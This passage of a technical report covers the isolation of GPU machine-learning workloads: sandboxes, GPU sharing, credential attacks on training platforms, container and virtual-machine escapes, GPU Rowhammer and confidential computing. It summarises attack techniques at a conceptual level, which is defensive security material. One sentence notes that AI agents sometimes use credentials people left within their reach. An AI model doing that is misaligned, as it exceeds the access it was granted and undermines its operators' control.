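Docker has started to offer the same method for its own sandboxes. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes the method as experimental and says it requires a GPU that nothing else is using.

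Kata is one of several systems built on micro virtual machines, which have only a few simulated devices and start quickly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared three other such systems with gVisor and ordinary containers. For each, they counted how many of 14 types of kernel feature, all linked to known attacks, were reachable from inside.

| Product and isolation engine | System calls the engine may make to the host | Attack-linked features reachable |
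|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 84 | 5 of 14 |
| E2B, with Firecracker | 55 | 7 of 14 |
| microsandbox, with libkrun | No filter | 11 of 14 |
| Daytona, with ordinary containers | No filter | 11 of 14 |
| Arrakis, with Cloud Hypervisor | Filter on all but one thread, size unknown | 12 of 14 |

The last column does not rank the products by safety, because code that exploits its guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine, whereas Daytona's containers run directly on the host's kernel. The results show that products with the same kind of boundary can differ greatly in how well their makers configured it, and that they also differ in how current they are. E2B's default version of Firecracker for self-hosting had not changed for 399 days. The published results for host access involved no GPUs, and attaching one would add a large driver or a physical device to what an attacker can reach.

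### Sharing one GPU among containers

A small model such as the letter-sorting one may use only a fraction of a modern GPU, so operators want to run several containers on one GPU. The methods for sharing a GPU differ in what they separate between containers.

| Method | What it separates | Which NVIDIA driver the container uses |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Only turns on the processor | The host's |
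| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Little, since programs run at the same time | The host's |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Processor cores, cache and memory, in hardware | The host's |
| vGPU | Virtual machines that share a card | The guest's, which works with another on the host |
| Whole card to a virtual machine | Everything on the card | The guest's |

NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) warns that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation, so one container can use up the GPU's memory or cause a fault that stops the others. Microsoft generally advises against time-slicing for production services with strict guarantees. Time-slicing suits a single team's experiments better than workloads from customers who don't trust each other.

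MIG splits a card into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own path through the memory system, including its own share of the cache, so heavy load on one instance doesn't slow the others. An operator can also time-slice a MIG instance, but the containers sharing it then have no such protection from one another. Containers on separate instances still share the host's driver, so MIG does not protect against driver flaws. vGPU gives each virtual machine its own guest driver, but Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* shows that the host needs an NVIDIA driver too.

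MIG's hardware separation is incomplete on at least one platform. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory and moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All MIG instances share those counters and the driver code that responds to them, so activity in one instance changes timings in another. From these timings, the researchers could usually tell which language model a neighboring instance was running and estimate the length of its prompts to within about five tokens on average, but they did not read the text itself.

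NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak reveals only coarse information and customers who don't trust each other don't share the fast link involved. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require a shared link. The leak would hardly matter to the letter-sorting team, but a company that keeps its choice of model or volume of traffic secret has good reason not to share a card with strangers.

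### A training job and a serving job

Suppose the letter-sorting team trains on four machines with eight GPUs each and serves the finished model on one GPU. The training job runs the team's own code on data the team selected, but it needs wide access. The serving job receives input from strangers but needs very little. A reasonable configuration for each looks like this:

| Restriction | Training job | Serving job |
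|---|---|---|
| User account | Ordinary user | Ordinary user |
| Capabilities | None, or one for locking memory | None |
| System-call filter | Runtime's default | Tailored, after thorough tests |
| File system | Read-only, plus scratch space and a checkpoint folder | Read-only, plus a small temporary directory |
| Incoming connections | From the job's other machines | From the team's gateway only |
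| Outgoing connections | To the job's other machines and storage | None |
| Storage access | Read data, add new checkpoints | Read one version of the weights |
| Cluster token | None | None |
| Boundary | Ordinary containers on reserved machines, or one virtual machine per host | gVisor or Kata |

The fast network causes most of the compromises in the training column. Machines in a large job exchange results after every step, usually through network cards that read and write memory directly. The cards need that memory to stay in place, which can require an extra capability. This traffic also bypasses the host's kernel, where Kubernetes network policies normally take effect, so the operator has to separate jobs in the network switches.

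gVisor is a poor fit for this job. It has its own network software, and the only device files on its GPU support list are NVIDIA's. A virtual machine that receives all of a host's GPUs is more promising. The Kata Containers project supports this for certain eight-GPU servers, where a container can request all eight cards along with the switches that connect them. Because the job fills the whole host anyway, the team loses nothing by not sharing the cards.

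Like deleting files, tailoring a system-call filter is risky for training, because blocking a rarely used call could stop a job days into its run. In a serving container, the same mistake requires one restart, and the team can test the server with realistic requests beforehand.

The checkpoint folder needs more careful access control than the rest of the file system, because a job that can overwrite old checkpoints can also destroy or alter them through a bug or an attack. Most training scripts only need permission to add files, not to change or delete them, and a separate process can clear out old files. The storage credential should expire within hours and renew automatically, since the run may last for days.

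The serving container needs no storage credential if the host mounts the weights as a read-only volume. It then doesn't need to open outgoing connections either. With those connections blocked, an attacker who sends a request that exploits a flaw in vLLM can't fetch more tools, change the weights or contact the rest of the cluster. The attacker can still read the letters that customers send and return them in the server's replies, because the server must be able to send replies. The restrictions also don't prevent requests from crashing the server or filling the GPU's memory, so the server needs limits on the size and number of requests.

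### What the stronger boundaries cost

Measurements of GPU performance under gVisor or Kata are hard to find. gVisor's documentation calls the GPU overhead negligible but gives no figures, and Kata's guide to GPU use doesn't discuss speed. The closest evidence comes from ordinary virtual machines with assigned GPUs and from gVisor without GPUs.

In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) ran three training workloads on a server with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, first directly and then in a virtual machine with the same number of processor cores and the same amount of memory. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine. The largest slowdown was 37%, for a model that finds tumors in medical scans, when it was trained on all eight GPUs. The processor has to prepare each scan before the GPUs can use it, and virtualization slows that work. The virtual machine also read its data through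 a shared folder, which may account for part of the gap.

Companies that sell or promote GPU platforms report much smaller losses. VMware measured 95% to 100% of normal speed for virtualized H100 GPUs in a standard inference benchmark. In a test by OpenNebula, the 95th-percentile response time changed by less than 3% at peak load. dstack found almost no difference in speed when training or running language models on one AMD MI300X. Hivenet found that eight GPUs in a virtual machine exchanged data as fast as on the bare server.

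These results differ partly because text needs far less preparation than medical scans and a language model does most of its work on the GPU. The letter-sorting team should expect a loss of a few percent. A team that trains on images or video should measure its own workload first. Moving the preparation onto the GPU would probably recover some of the loss.

gVisor's cost depends mainly on how often a program makes system calls. If a task takes time T and makes n calls, each of which takes an extra time δ, the slowdown is roughly

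nδ / T.

In a hypothetical example, a 500-millisecond request that makes 2,000 system calls, each 2 microseconds slower, takes 4 milliseconds longer, or 0.8%. GPU calculations make few system calls once they are under way, and according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, ordinary memory access is no slower after setup. In a post published by gVisor (2021), engineers at the Chinese company Ant reported that, after considerable tuning, overhead was less than 1% for 70% of their applications and less than 3% for another 25%.

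The slowdown is greater for file and network traffic. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that file access was slower under both gVisor and Kata than under ordinary containers, and that gVisor's network throughput was far below that of every other system tested. The tests are five years old, so the gap may have narrowed. Slow file access would affect a serving container mainly at startup, when it loads the weights. Both slowdowns would affect a training job that continually reads data and exchanges results.

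Compatibility was once a stronger objection to gVisor than speed. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 programming tasks both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor, compared with 86.78% in ordinary containers. After engineers fixed the differences they found, gVisor's rate rose to 86.91%. None of the tasks used a GPU. gVisor (2023) warned that the project had tested only some PyTorch workloads. GPU support has grown since then, but unusual GPU programs may still need a command that nvproxy doesn't support.

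A team can choose a different boundary for each workload. Superuser, a publication of the foundation behind Kata, notes that Kubernetes users can keep their images and select a runtime for each workload. The letter-sorting team could therefore put only its serving container, the one strangers can reach, under gVisor or Kata.

### Credentials on the training platform

All of these restrictions apply to code inside a container. A training platform also has notebooks, a scheduler that starts jobs, and a registry that stores finished models, and anyone with the right credential can use them. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on such platforms by IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to test their defenses. Each attack began with a stolen credential, and none depended on a flaw in a container image or an escape from a container.

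In one case, the testers took over a data scientist's account and opened a notebook that contained the password for a model-tracking server in plain text, which they could use to download the company's models. A perfect scan result for the notebook's container and a signature from the right identity would not have prevented this.

In another case, the testers found an access token for the company's code repository on a shared drive. They used it to change a training project, and the platform automatically fetched the new version and ran it. They then found more credentials in environment variables on the training machine. An admission policy would not have stopped this, because the altered project ran inside an environment the company had approved. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have been a better defense.

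The scheduler needs the same protection, since anyone who can submit a job can run code with that job's access. The critical flaw in the job-distribution program Ray lets attackers do this without any credential. On Kubernetes, a stolen service-account token with permission to create jobs is nearly as useful to an attacker, who can use it to start a validated image with a different command.

An attacker can do serious harm with fairly modest permissions. On Amazon's SageMaker platform, Hawkins needed only read access to the platform and its storage to steal a model. To replace one with a malicious version, he needed write access to the storage but only read access to the platform. Many companies probably give their data scientists these permissions. The malicious model was a pickle file, so it ran the testers' code as soon as a server loaded it.

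Hawkins recommends keeping passwords in a secret manager instead of in notebooks, requiring a second factor at login, setting expiry dates on access tokens and shutting down idle machines. He also suggests searching the platform's logs for an account that lists the models, downloads one and then uploads a replacement within 24 hours. A data scientist may do this legitimately, so an alert should prompt a question to the owner rather than an automatic block.

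AI agents increasingly run in these environments too, and models sometimes use credentials that people have left within their reach.

The letter-sorting team can limit the damage by dividing permissions among the stages. Notebooks can read training data but can't write to the store of released models. The training job can only add checkpoints. A release workflow, which nobody can run without a colleague's approval, copies the tested weights to the release store and signs them. The server can only read from that store. Someone who steals a data scientist's password could still copy the training data and waste GPU time. To change what the server runs, they would also need a colleague to approve the release, and the server would reject any weights file whose hash or signature didn't match.

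## Demonstrated attacks on container isolation in GPU machines

Researchers have broken out of containers and reached the host through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, through the Linux kernel, and by flipping bits in a GPU's memory. In 2026, one team took over a host from inside a virtual machine. These demonstrations prove that the attacks work on the versions and hardware tested, but they don't measure how often criminals use them. Exploiting the Toolkit flaws of 2024 and 2025 requires a malicious image, which an admission policy can keep out. For the kernel and memory attacks, an attacker only needs to run code, and could do so by exploiting a server that started from a validated image.

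### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The Toolkit uses administrator rights on the host to set up GPU access before a container starts. An ordinary user account, dropped capabilities and a system-call filter restrict the program inside the container, but not the Toolkit.

The attacker's program is not yet running at that point, but the files and settings in the attacker's image are already in place. If the helper relies on them, the attacker can steer a program that controls the host. The attacker does not need to break the namespaces or the filter, because the helper works outside them.

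The first published flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-0132, was a race condition in which an attacker swaps a file after a program checks that it is harmless but before the program opens it. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists Toolkit 1.16.1 and earlier as vulnerable in the default configuration, where a crafted image could gain access to the host's file system. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reported in February 2025 that NVIDIA had worked with the researchers who found the flaw to close the remaining gap, tracked as CVE-2025-23359. A team that updated promptly in September may therefore have remained exposed for months. The usual remedy is to open the file once, then check and use that same open file.

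The third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, did not depend on a race condition. Wiz, the Google-owned cloud security company that found all three flaws, describes it in *NVIDIAScape*. One of the Toolkit's hooks (small programs that the runtime calls at set points) inherited settings from the image, which let the image's author make the hook run their own code as root on the host. A malicious image could be built from a three-line recipe, so the attack took little skill. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0. NVIDIA fixed it in Toolkit 1.17.8 and in version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the Toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the hook.

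Another vulnerability followed on July 1, 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another race between check and use that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. The public description does not specify whether the attacker needs a crafted image. Red Hat lists no suitable workaround, so the remedy is to update.

| Flaw | Class | Vulnerable Toolkit versions | Fixed in | Score |
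|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race between check and use | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Incomplete fix of that race | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Hook used settings from the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 9.0 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race between check and use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | 8.5 |

Workarounds did not carry over from one flaw to the next. The first flaw did not affect the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way of describing devices to a runtime, so switching to CDI was a reasonable defense in 2024. But in Toolkit versions before 1.17.5, CDI was the only mode affected by the third flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A team that had switched to CDI and then put off updates would have been exposed to it.

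These attacks would have done less damage under Kata Containers, where the equivalent tool runs inside a virtual machine. A malicious image would have taken over the guest instead of the host.

### Why shared clouds cannot rely on validated images

An admission policy protects the letter-sorting team against such an image, unless an attacker compromises the team's release workflow or adds the malicious files through a base image or a package. A vulnerability scan of the image would probably miss the attack, because a newly written malicious file has no CVE number and the flawed Toolkit is on the host.

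For the Toolkit flaws, Wiz advises first updating hosts that are likely to run untrusted or public images. Internet-facing servers usually come first, but Wiz points out that internet exposure is irrelevant here because the attack arrives inside the image.

Origin checks protect a cloud provider that runs customers' images much less than they protect the team, because the customer writes the code, runs the build and signs the result. An image can have the right digest, a valid signature and accurate provenance, and still contain an attack on the host. The provider could require an approved base image, but customers would still add their own layers and run their own programs. After an attack, the provider can use origin checks to identify the customer responsible, but the checks don't protect the other customers on the machine.

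On a shared GPU machine, an attacker with root on the host can access other customers' data and models. Wiz had already reached sensitive customer data at two providers, Replicate and DigitalOcean, through similar escapes. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported Wiz's estimate that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments. That figure probably overstates the danger from hostile customers, because many companies with a vulnerable Toolkit run only their own images.

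Shared clouds need isolation that works even when a container image is malicious, and Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. The cloud company Vercel applied this principle when designing its service for running untrusted code. According to IT Brief New Zealand, each customer's container runs inside its own Firecracker micro virtual machine, and Vercel assumes that the customer's code controls both the container and the virtual machine's kernel. The host applies the network rules, so code in the sandbox can't turn them off.

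A company with no outside customers can face the same problem on a smaller scale. If its staff or AI agents run whatever code they like in a notebook, the cluster has validated the notebook's image but not the code. That code can't exploit the Toolkit flaws that require a crafted image, but it can try to exploit kernel flaws.

### Kernel flaws that default filters let through

On September 22, 2026, the security company DepthFirst published an exploit that lets an attacker in an ordinary container gain root access to the host. The flaw, CVE-2026-80521, is a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's code for Unix sockets, which let programs on one machine exchange data. The kernel keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when an attacker may have put something else there. The default system-call filters of Docker and Kubernetes do not stop the attack because they permit these sockets,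 according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026).

A stricter filter is hard to apply to machine learning because PyTorch uses Unix sockets to pass data between the processes that load training examples. gVisor would probably help more, since its own kernel handles these sockets. DepthFirst recommends micro virtual machines for untrusted code.

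The delay in patching made the vulnerability more dangerous than its severity score of 7.8 suggests. Kernel developers released a fix on August 6, in versions 7.2 and 7.1.10. By September 23, almost seven weeks later, Ubuntu had not shipped it for any of its affected long-term releases (22.04, 24.04 and 26.04), so operators running them were vulnerable even if they installed every update on the day it came out. DepthFirst had already published working attack code for 26.04.

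DepthFirst found the flaw using its AI model and a testing system that people operated. A researcher at OpenAI independently reported the same flaw at about the same time, so criminals with similar tools can probably find others. DepthFirst concludes that organizations should stop treating containers as a security boundary. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI tools for finding such flaws, but the year's other kernel flaws support it.

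AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a free Linux system, announced on June 30 that an unprivileged user inside a container could get a root shell on the host by exploiting a flaw in the code that handles fragments of network packets. The flaw affected AlmaLinux 10 but not the two older releases. In July the company patched three more kernel flaws. *Januscape and Bad Epoll* (Lukoshko, 2026) covers two of them, CVE-2026-53359 and CVE-2026-46242. *GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) kernel privilege escalation* (Lukoshko, 2026), published three days later, covers the third, which gives an ordinary user root. On AlmaLinux 10, kernel 6.12.0-211.32.1 or later fixes GhostLock, and the previous build fixed the other two.

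Each of these updates requires a reboot, which stops every container on the machine. A serving cluster can restart one machine at a time, so the disruption is small. A training job spread over four machines has to save a checkpoint and stop completely, which gives its operators a reason to delay the update. Delay is less risky if the job runs only the team's own code on reserved machines.

### PwnEscape and the limits of virtual machines

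A virtual machine would have confined most of these attacks to the guest's kernel, but it still depends on the host's kernel for some services, such as networking. In August 2026, Vercel offered prizes totaling $1 million to anyone who could break its sandboxes. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai writes in *PwnEscape* that the team found a flaw within three days. The flaw was in the host's networking code, not the hypervisor. The code checked a packet from the guest and then let information supplied by the guest change it, which is again a gap between a check and a use.

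The results on live machines were much more modest than those in the laboratory. On Vercel's production sandboxes, a guest could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet, and could keep sending packets. Vercel said that nobody had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo, using his own machines set up to match Vercel's, could also crash the host with two packets and take administrator control of it. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the kernel's maintainers rated the flaw, CVE-2026-99999, at 9.3. *Firecracker VM Escape*, a second post by Yibelo, describes running code as root on the host from inside a Firecracker virtual machine.

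The flaw is relevant to GPU machines, although the published accounts do not mention them, because a guest's network traffic normally passes through the host's kernel whether or not the guest has a GPU. A host that runs Kata Containers therefore probably needs the fix too. The fix adds a check at five places in the networking code. Its author describes it as a partial measure, so operators should expect further updates.

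Virtual machines remain useful despite PwnEscape. An attacker who can run code in an ordinary container can try hundreds of system calls against the host's kernel, whereas Yibelo could reach it only through the narrow path that network packets take. Vercel's sandboxes were also unusually well hardened, and pwn.ai found no mistakes in their configuration. In a shared cloud, a host running virtual machines needs kernel updates as urgently as one running containers.

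### Bit flips in GPU memory

The next attacks exploit a physical weakness in memory chips. These chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can drain charge from a neighboring row until a bit there flips, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have used it against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. On a GPU, the attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program on the card.

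*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that such bit flips can give an attacker control of a whole machine. A GPU's memory holds the page tables that translate each program's memory addresses into physical locations. A flip in the right entry can redirect the attacker's program to the page tables themselves, which lets it read or change anything in the GPU's memory. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, the University of Toronto researchers read secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and extracted a language model's weights. They also cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in a computing library.

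They then reached the host by using the GPU to corrupt the GPU driver's data. The IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, was on but did not stop the attack, because the GPU must be able to write to some of the driver's data and the driver used that data without checking it.

The researchers had turned off the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra data to detect and repair flipped bits. NVIDIA had recommended ECC as a defense against Rowhammer since July 2025. ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

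Three of these researchers and one other then defeated ECC as well in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They developed a more intense hammering method and tested it on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they got between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first published Rowhammer attack on a GPU.

ECC on these cards adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. In a code of this type, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. One flip leaves the data closest to the original pattern, so the card can repair it. Two flips can leave it halfway between valid patterns, so the card detects the error but can't repair it. Three flips can leave it one bit away from a different valid pattern, and the card then changes the data to that wrong pattern without warning.

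With ECC on, Lin and colleagues hammered four sections (banks) of the A6000's memory and produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it silently got wrong. Both kinds led to control of the host, though under different conditions:

| Attack on the RTX A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GPUThor, with a silent error | On | On | Root on the host |
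| GPUThor, with a detected error | On | Off | Root on the host, before the GPU shuts down |

In the last case, the attack works because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error. The researchers took four days to find suitable places in memory without triggering errors, and then less than two minutes to carry out the attack.

It is much easier just to crash the card. A detected error stops every program on it until somebody resets it, and the researchers caused about one an hour. If an attack takes t hours to crash a machine and the repair takes r hours, the machine is out of service for a share of the time equal to

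r / (t + r).

With t = 1.02 and a typical repair time of 0.3 hours, that comes to about 23%, or five and a half hours a day.

These results apply to a narrow range of hardware. The same method caused no flips on the A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or the newer Ada generation of workstation cards, which may have better defenses or need a different hammering pattern. Most GPUs for training large models use HBM memory, and the A30 was the only HBM card the researchers listed, so the study is weak evidence about the risk on an H100. The researchers also flipped bits on rented cloud cards, but they tried to take over a host only on their own A6000.

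ECC is still worth having because it reduced more than 100,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 to a single silent error in the memory tested. The IOMMU is also worth turning on because it blocks the route from a detected error to the host. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the researchers also recommend not sharing a card between customers, restricting untrusted GPU programs and watching the card's error counts. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

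Giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine should also limit the damage, because the driver that the GPU can corrupt then runs in the guest. Neither paper tested whether an attacker could take over the host in this setup. The letter-sorting team's simplest defense is to keep strangers' programs off its GPUs. Its customers send text, not GPU code, so an attacker would first have to take over the server.

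### The driver bulletin of September 30, 2026

GPU software on the host also has a large and growing list of ordinary flaws. On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 vulnerabilities in its GPU driver, 63 of high severity and 35 of medium. Including its vGPU software, the total was 114, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws across the same products in May, the worst with a score of 8.8.

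The flaws were probably in the driver already, and better tools for finding them, including AI, may account for much of the eightfold increase in four months. Not all 98 flaws offer a way out of a container, since some affect only Windows and others only crash the machine or leak information. But many are in the part of the driver that runs in the kernel, where a successful attack can give control of the host. In December 2026 the South Korean provider NHN Cloud reported a breach through NVIDIA driver flaws, but it has not disclosed which ones, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

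None of the 98 would appear in a scan of the letter-sorting team's image, because the driver isn't in it. The image could pass every check on October 1 and start on a host with all the Linux flaws unpatched. The team therefore needs a second inventory that lists the kernel, driver and Toolkit versions on each host. Kubernetes can use host labels to decide where containers run, so the team can label each host with its driver version and keep new containers off hosts with outdated drivers.

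### Evidence of real use

Public records show little criminal use of the flaws that researchers demonstrated on GPU software, but the records are weak evidence. MITRE's entry for CVE-2025-23266 includes a CISA assessment that nobody was exploiting the flaw, but CISA made it within a day of the entry's publication, too early to mean much. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), the record for the 2026 Toolkit flaw, is more useful. In mid-November, more than four months after disclosure, it listed no attacks or public attack code and put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.4%.

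A lack of reports could mean that attackers ignored these flaws or that victims failed to notice attacks. Someone with root on a host can alter its logs, and stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place.

Attackers do use container escapes. In June 2026 iThome reported a CISA warning that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw that can let code escape a container. The security company Kaspersky had earlier linked the flaw to a supply-chain attack. The flaw had been public for four years, so a host still vulnerable to it had probably missed years of updates.

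## Environments that prove their state through hardware

An administrator with root on a host, or an attacker who gains root by escaping a container, can bypass nearly everything the letter-sorting team has set up, including the digest check, because the host performs that check. Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't protect them from someone with root, who can read the decrypted weights from memory while the server runs.

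Confidential computing moves this trust from the host to the processor. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and signs a report of the software that the machine loaded. In remote attestation, a distant party checks that report, usually before handing over a secret. The team then has to trust the chipmakers, but not the cloud provider's administrators. The protection reduces a GPU's throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mostly on the serving software. Since 2025, researchers have forged the reports with equipment costing less than $1,000.

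### From encrypted memory to a key for the weights

AMD's version for servers is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Both protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. The team first encrypts its weights and gives the key to a key broker, a program on a machine that the team trusts. Starting the server then goes like this:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so the host can stop the machine but sees only scrambled data if it reads the memory.
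2. As the machine boots, the processor measures (hashes) the software it loads.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode and sets up an encrypted connection to the virtual machine. On a server with several GPUs, the links between them carry encrypted traffic too.
4. The virtual machine collects a signed report from the processor and another from the GPU. Both include a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
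5. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with expected values.
6. If everything matches, the key broker releases the key for the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and copies them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

The measurements in step 2 work much like the hashes in an image manifest. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, TDX keeps one register for the machine's initial contents and several more for what loads later in the boot process. Software can't set one of these later registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

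new value = H(old value ∥ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ∥ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a different kernel leaves a different value that later software can't undo.

A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine chip. As Kvant Cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) points out, trust in the workload has to come from comparing the measurements with trusted values. Every update to the virtual machine's kernel or firmware changes these values, so the team has to add new ones and remove the old ones. If the old values remain, a dishonest host can boot an old version with known flaws and still get the key.

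The verifier also has to run where the host's owner can't tamper with it. A cloud customer who uses the provider's own verifier is still trusting the provider. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of one Google Cloud service can have Intel check the reports instead, before any keys are released.

### How the image digest enters the report

The boot measurements cover the virtual machine's firmware and kernel but not the container image, which is loaded later. Confidential Containers, an open-source project based on Kata Containers, addresses this gap. Kata's agent inside the virtual machine receives instructions, such as which image to start, from a runtime on the host. The host could be malicious or compromised, so the agent needs a way to determine which instructions to refuse.

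Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, compare three solutions. One is to restrict the requests Kubernetes can make, but its interface is huge and keeps growing. Another is to log every instruction for the verifier to replay, but that is hard to check, and some processors have no registers that software can extend after launch. The third, which Kata's agent now supports, is a policy inside the virtual machine. A tool reads the team's deployment file and writes a policy that names the image by digest. The agent accepts only instructions that the policy allows, with some leeway for details that Kubernetes fills in, such as the addresses of other services.

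A policy that the host could quietly edit would be useless, so attestation has to cover it as well. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to using Confidential Containers with its GPUs, tells engineers to attach the policy to the workload's deployment file for this reason. If D is the image's digest and P(D) is the text of a policy that allows only that image, the signed evidence in effect commits to

H(P(D)).

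Changing one byte of the image changes D, which changes the policy needed to run it, which changes the hash.

Teams that release often may prefer to name a signer instead of a digest, which the project also supports. Confidential DevHub's *Configure the Trustee operator* describes a setup in which the virtual machine receives the image-signature policy only after it passes attestation, and then requests the public key to check the signature. New releases no longer change the expected values, but the host can start any older image the team has signed.

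### A changed image and a withheld key

Suppose the letter-sorting team's serving image has the digest 9f2c… and the policy that allows it has the hash 41d7…. The team gives the verifier 41d7… and the expected boot measurements.

An administrator at the cloud provider who wants the weights builds an image with the same server plus a small program that sends them to him. The image's digest is 77ab…. If he just swaps the images, the agent inside the virtual machine finds that this digest does not match the policy and does not start the container.

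So the administrator also edits the policy to allow 77ab…. The agent accepts the new image and the container starts. But the edited policy has a different hash, say c08e…, and the processor signs a report that reflects it. Because c08e… doesn't match the expected 41d7…, the verifier refuses the request, and the administrator can't open the encrypted file even though the server is running.

His remaining option is to replace the agent with one that ignores policies. The agent is part of the system that the virtual machine boots from, so replacing it changes a boot measurement, and the verifier again refuses.

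None of this protects the weights from a flaw in the approved image. If an outsider sends a request that exploits vLLM, their code runs inside the virtual machine, where the weights are already decrypted. Attestation would still succeed because the machine did load the approved software. Confidential computing therefore supplements the team's existing scanning and network rules but does not replace them.

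A team should test that the key broker refuses a changed image before relying on it to do so. The quick test in NVIDIA's guide ends with "Access denied by policy" because the test client presents no valid evidence at all. This shows that the key broker is reachable but gives little evidence that it would detect a changed image. The same guide warns that version 0.21.0 of Trustee, the project's verifier and key broker, comes with a setup file that fetches Trustee's own images by the tag "latest", so they aren't pinned. NVIDIA lists the digests to use instead.

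### What the protection costs on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing low overhead, but they also published unfavorable results. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, using the same disks and models and changing only whether the protection was on. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on a single rented H100, a GPU from the older Hopper generation.

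| GPUs and model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| 1 H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| 1 B200, Qwen3-8B, standard server software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| 1 B200, Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion parameters) | 16 to 64 at once | 2% to 3% |
| 1 B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched server software | 1 to 32 at once | Under 1% |
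| 4 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), patched | 32 at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s, the same model | 32 at once, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| 8 B200s, the same model | 32 at once, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

Wang and colleagues report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode, while the table always divides by the normal speed. They also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token of an answer.

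The usual explanation for these losses, that the processor has to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU, is right for loading a model. Asad and Grunseid measured about 52 GB per second without protection and between 3.5 and 10 GB per second with it, depending on the test. At those speeds, a 16 GB model would take about 0.3 seconds to copy normally and 1.6 to 4.6 seconds in confidential mode. The delay is negligible for a server that loads one model and runs for months, but it adds up for one that keeps swapping models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found that an H100 swapping models had 45% to 70% higher throughput without the protection, mainly because encryption slows loading.

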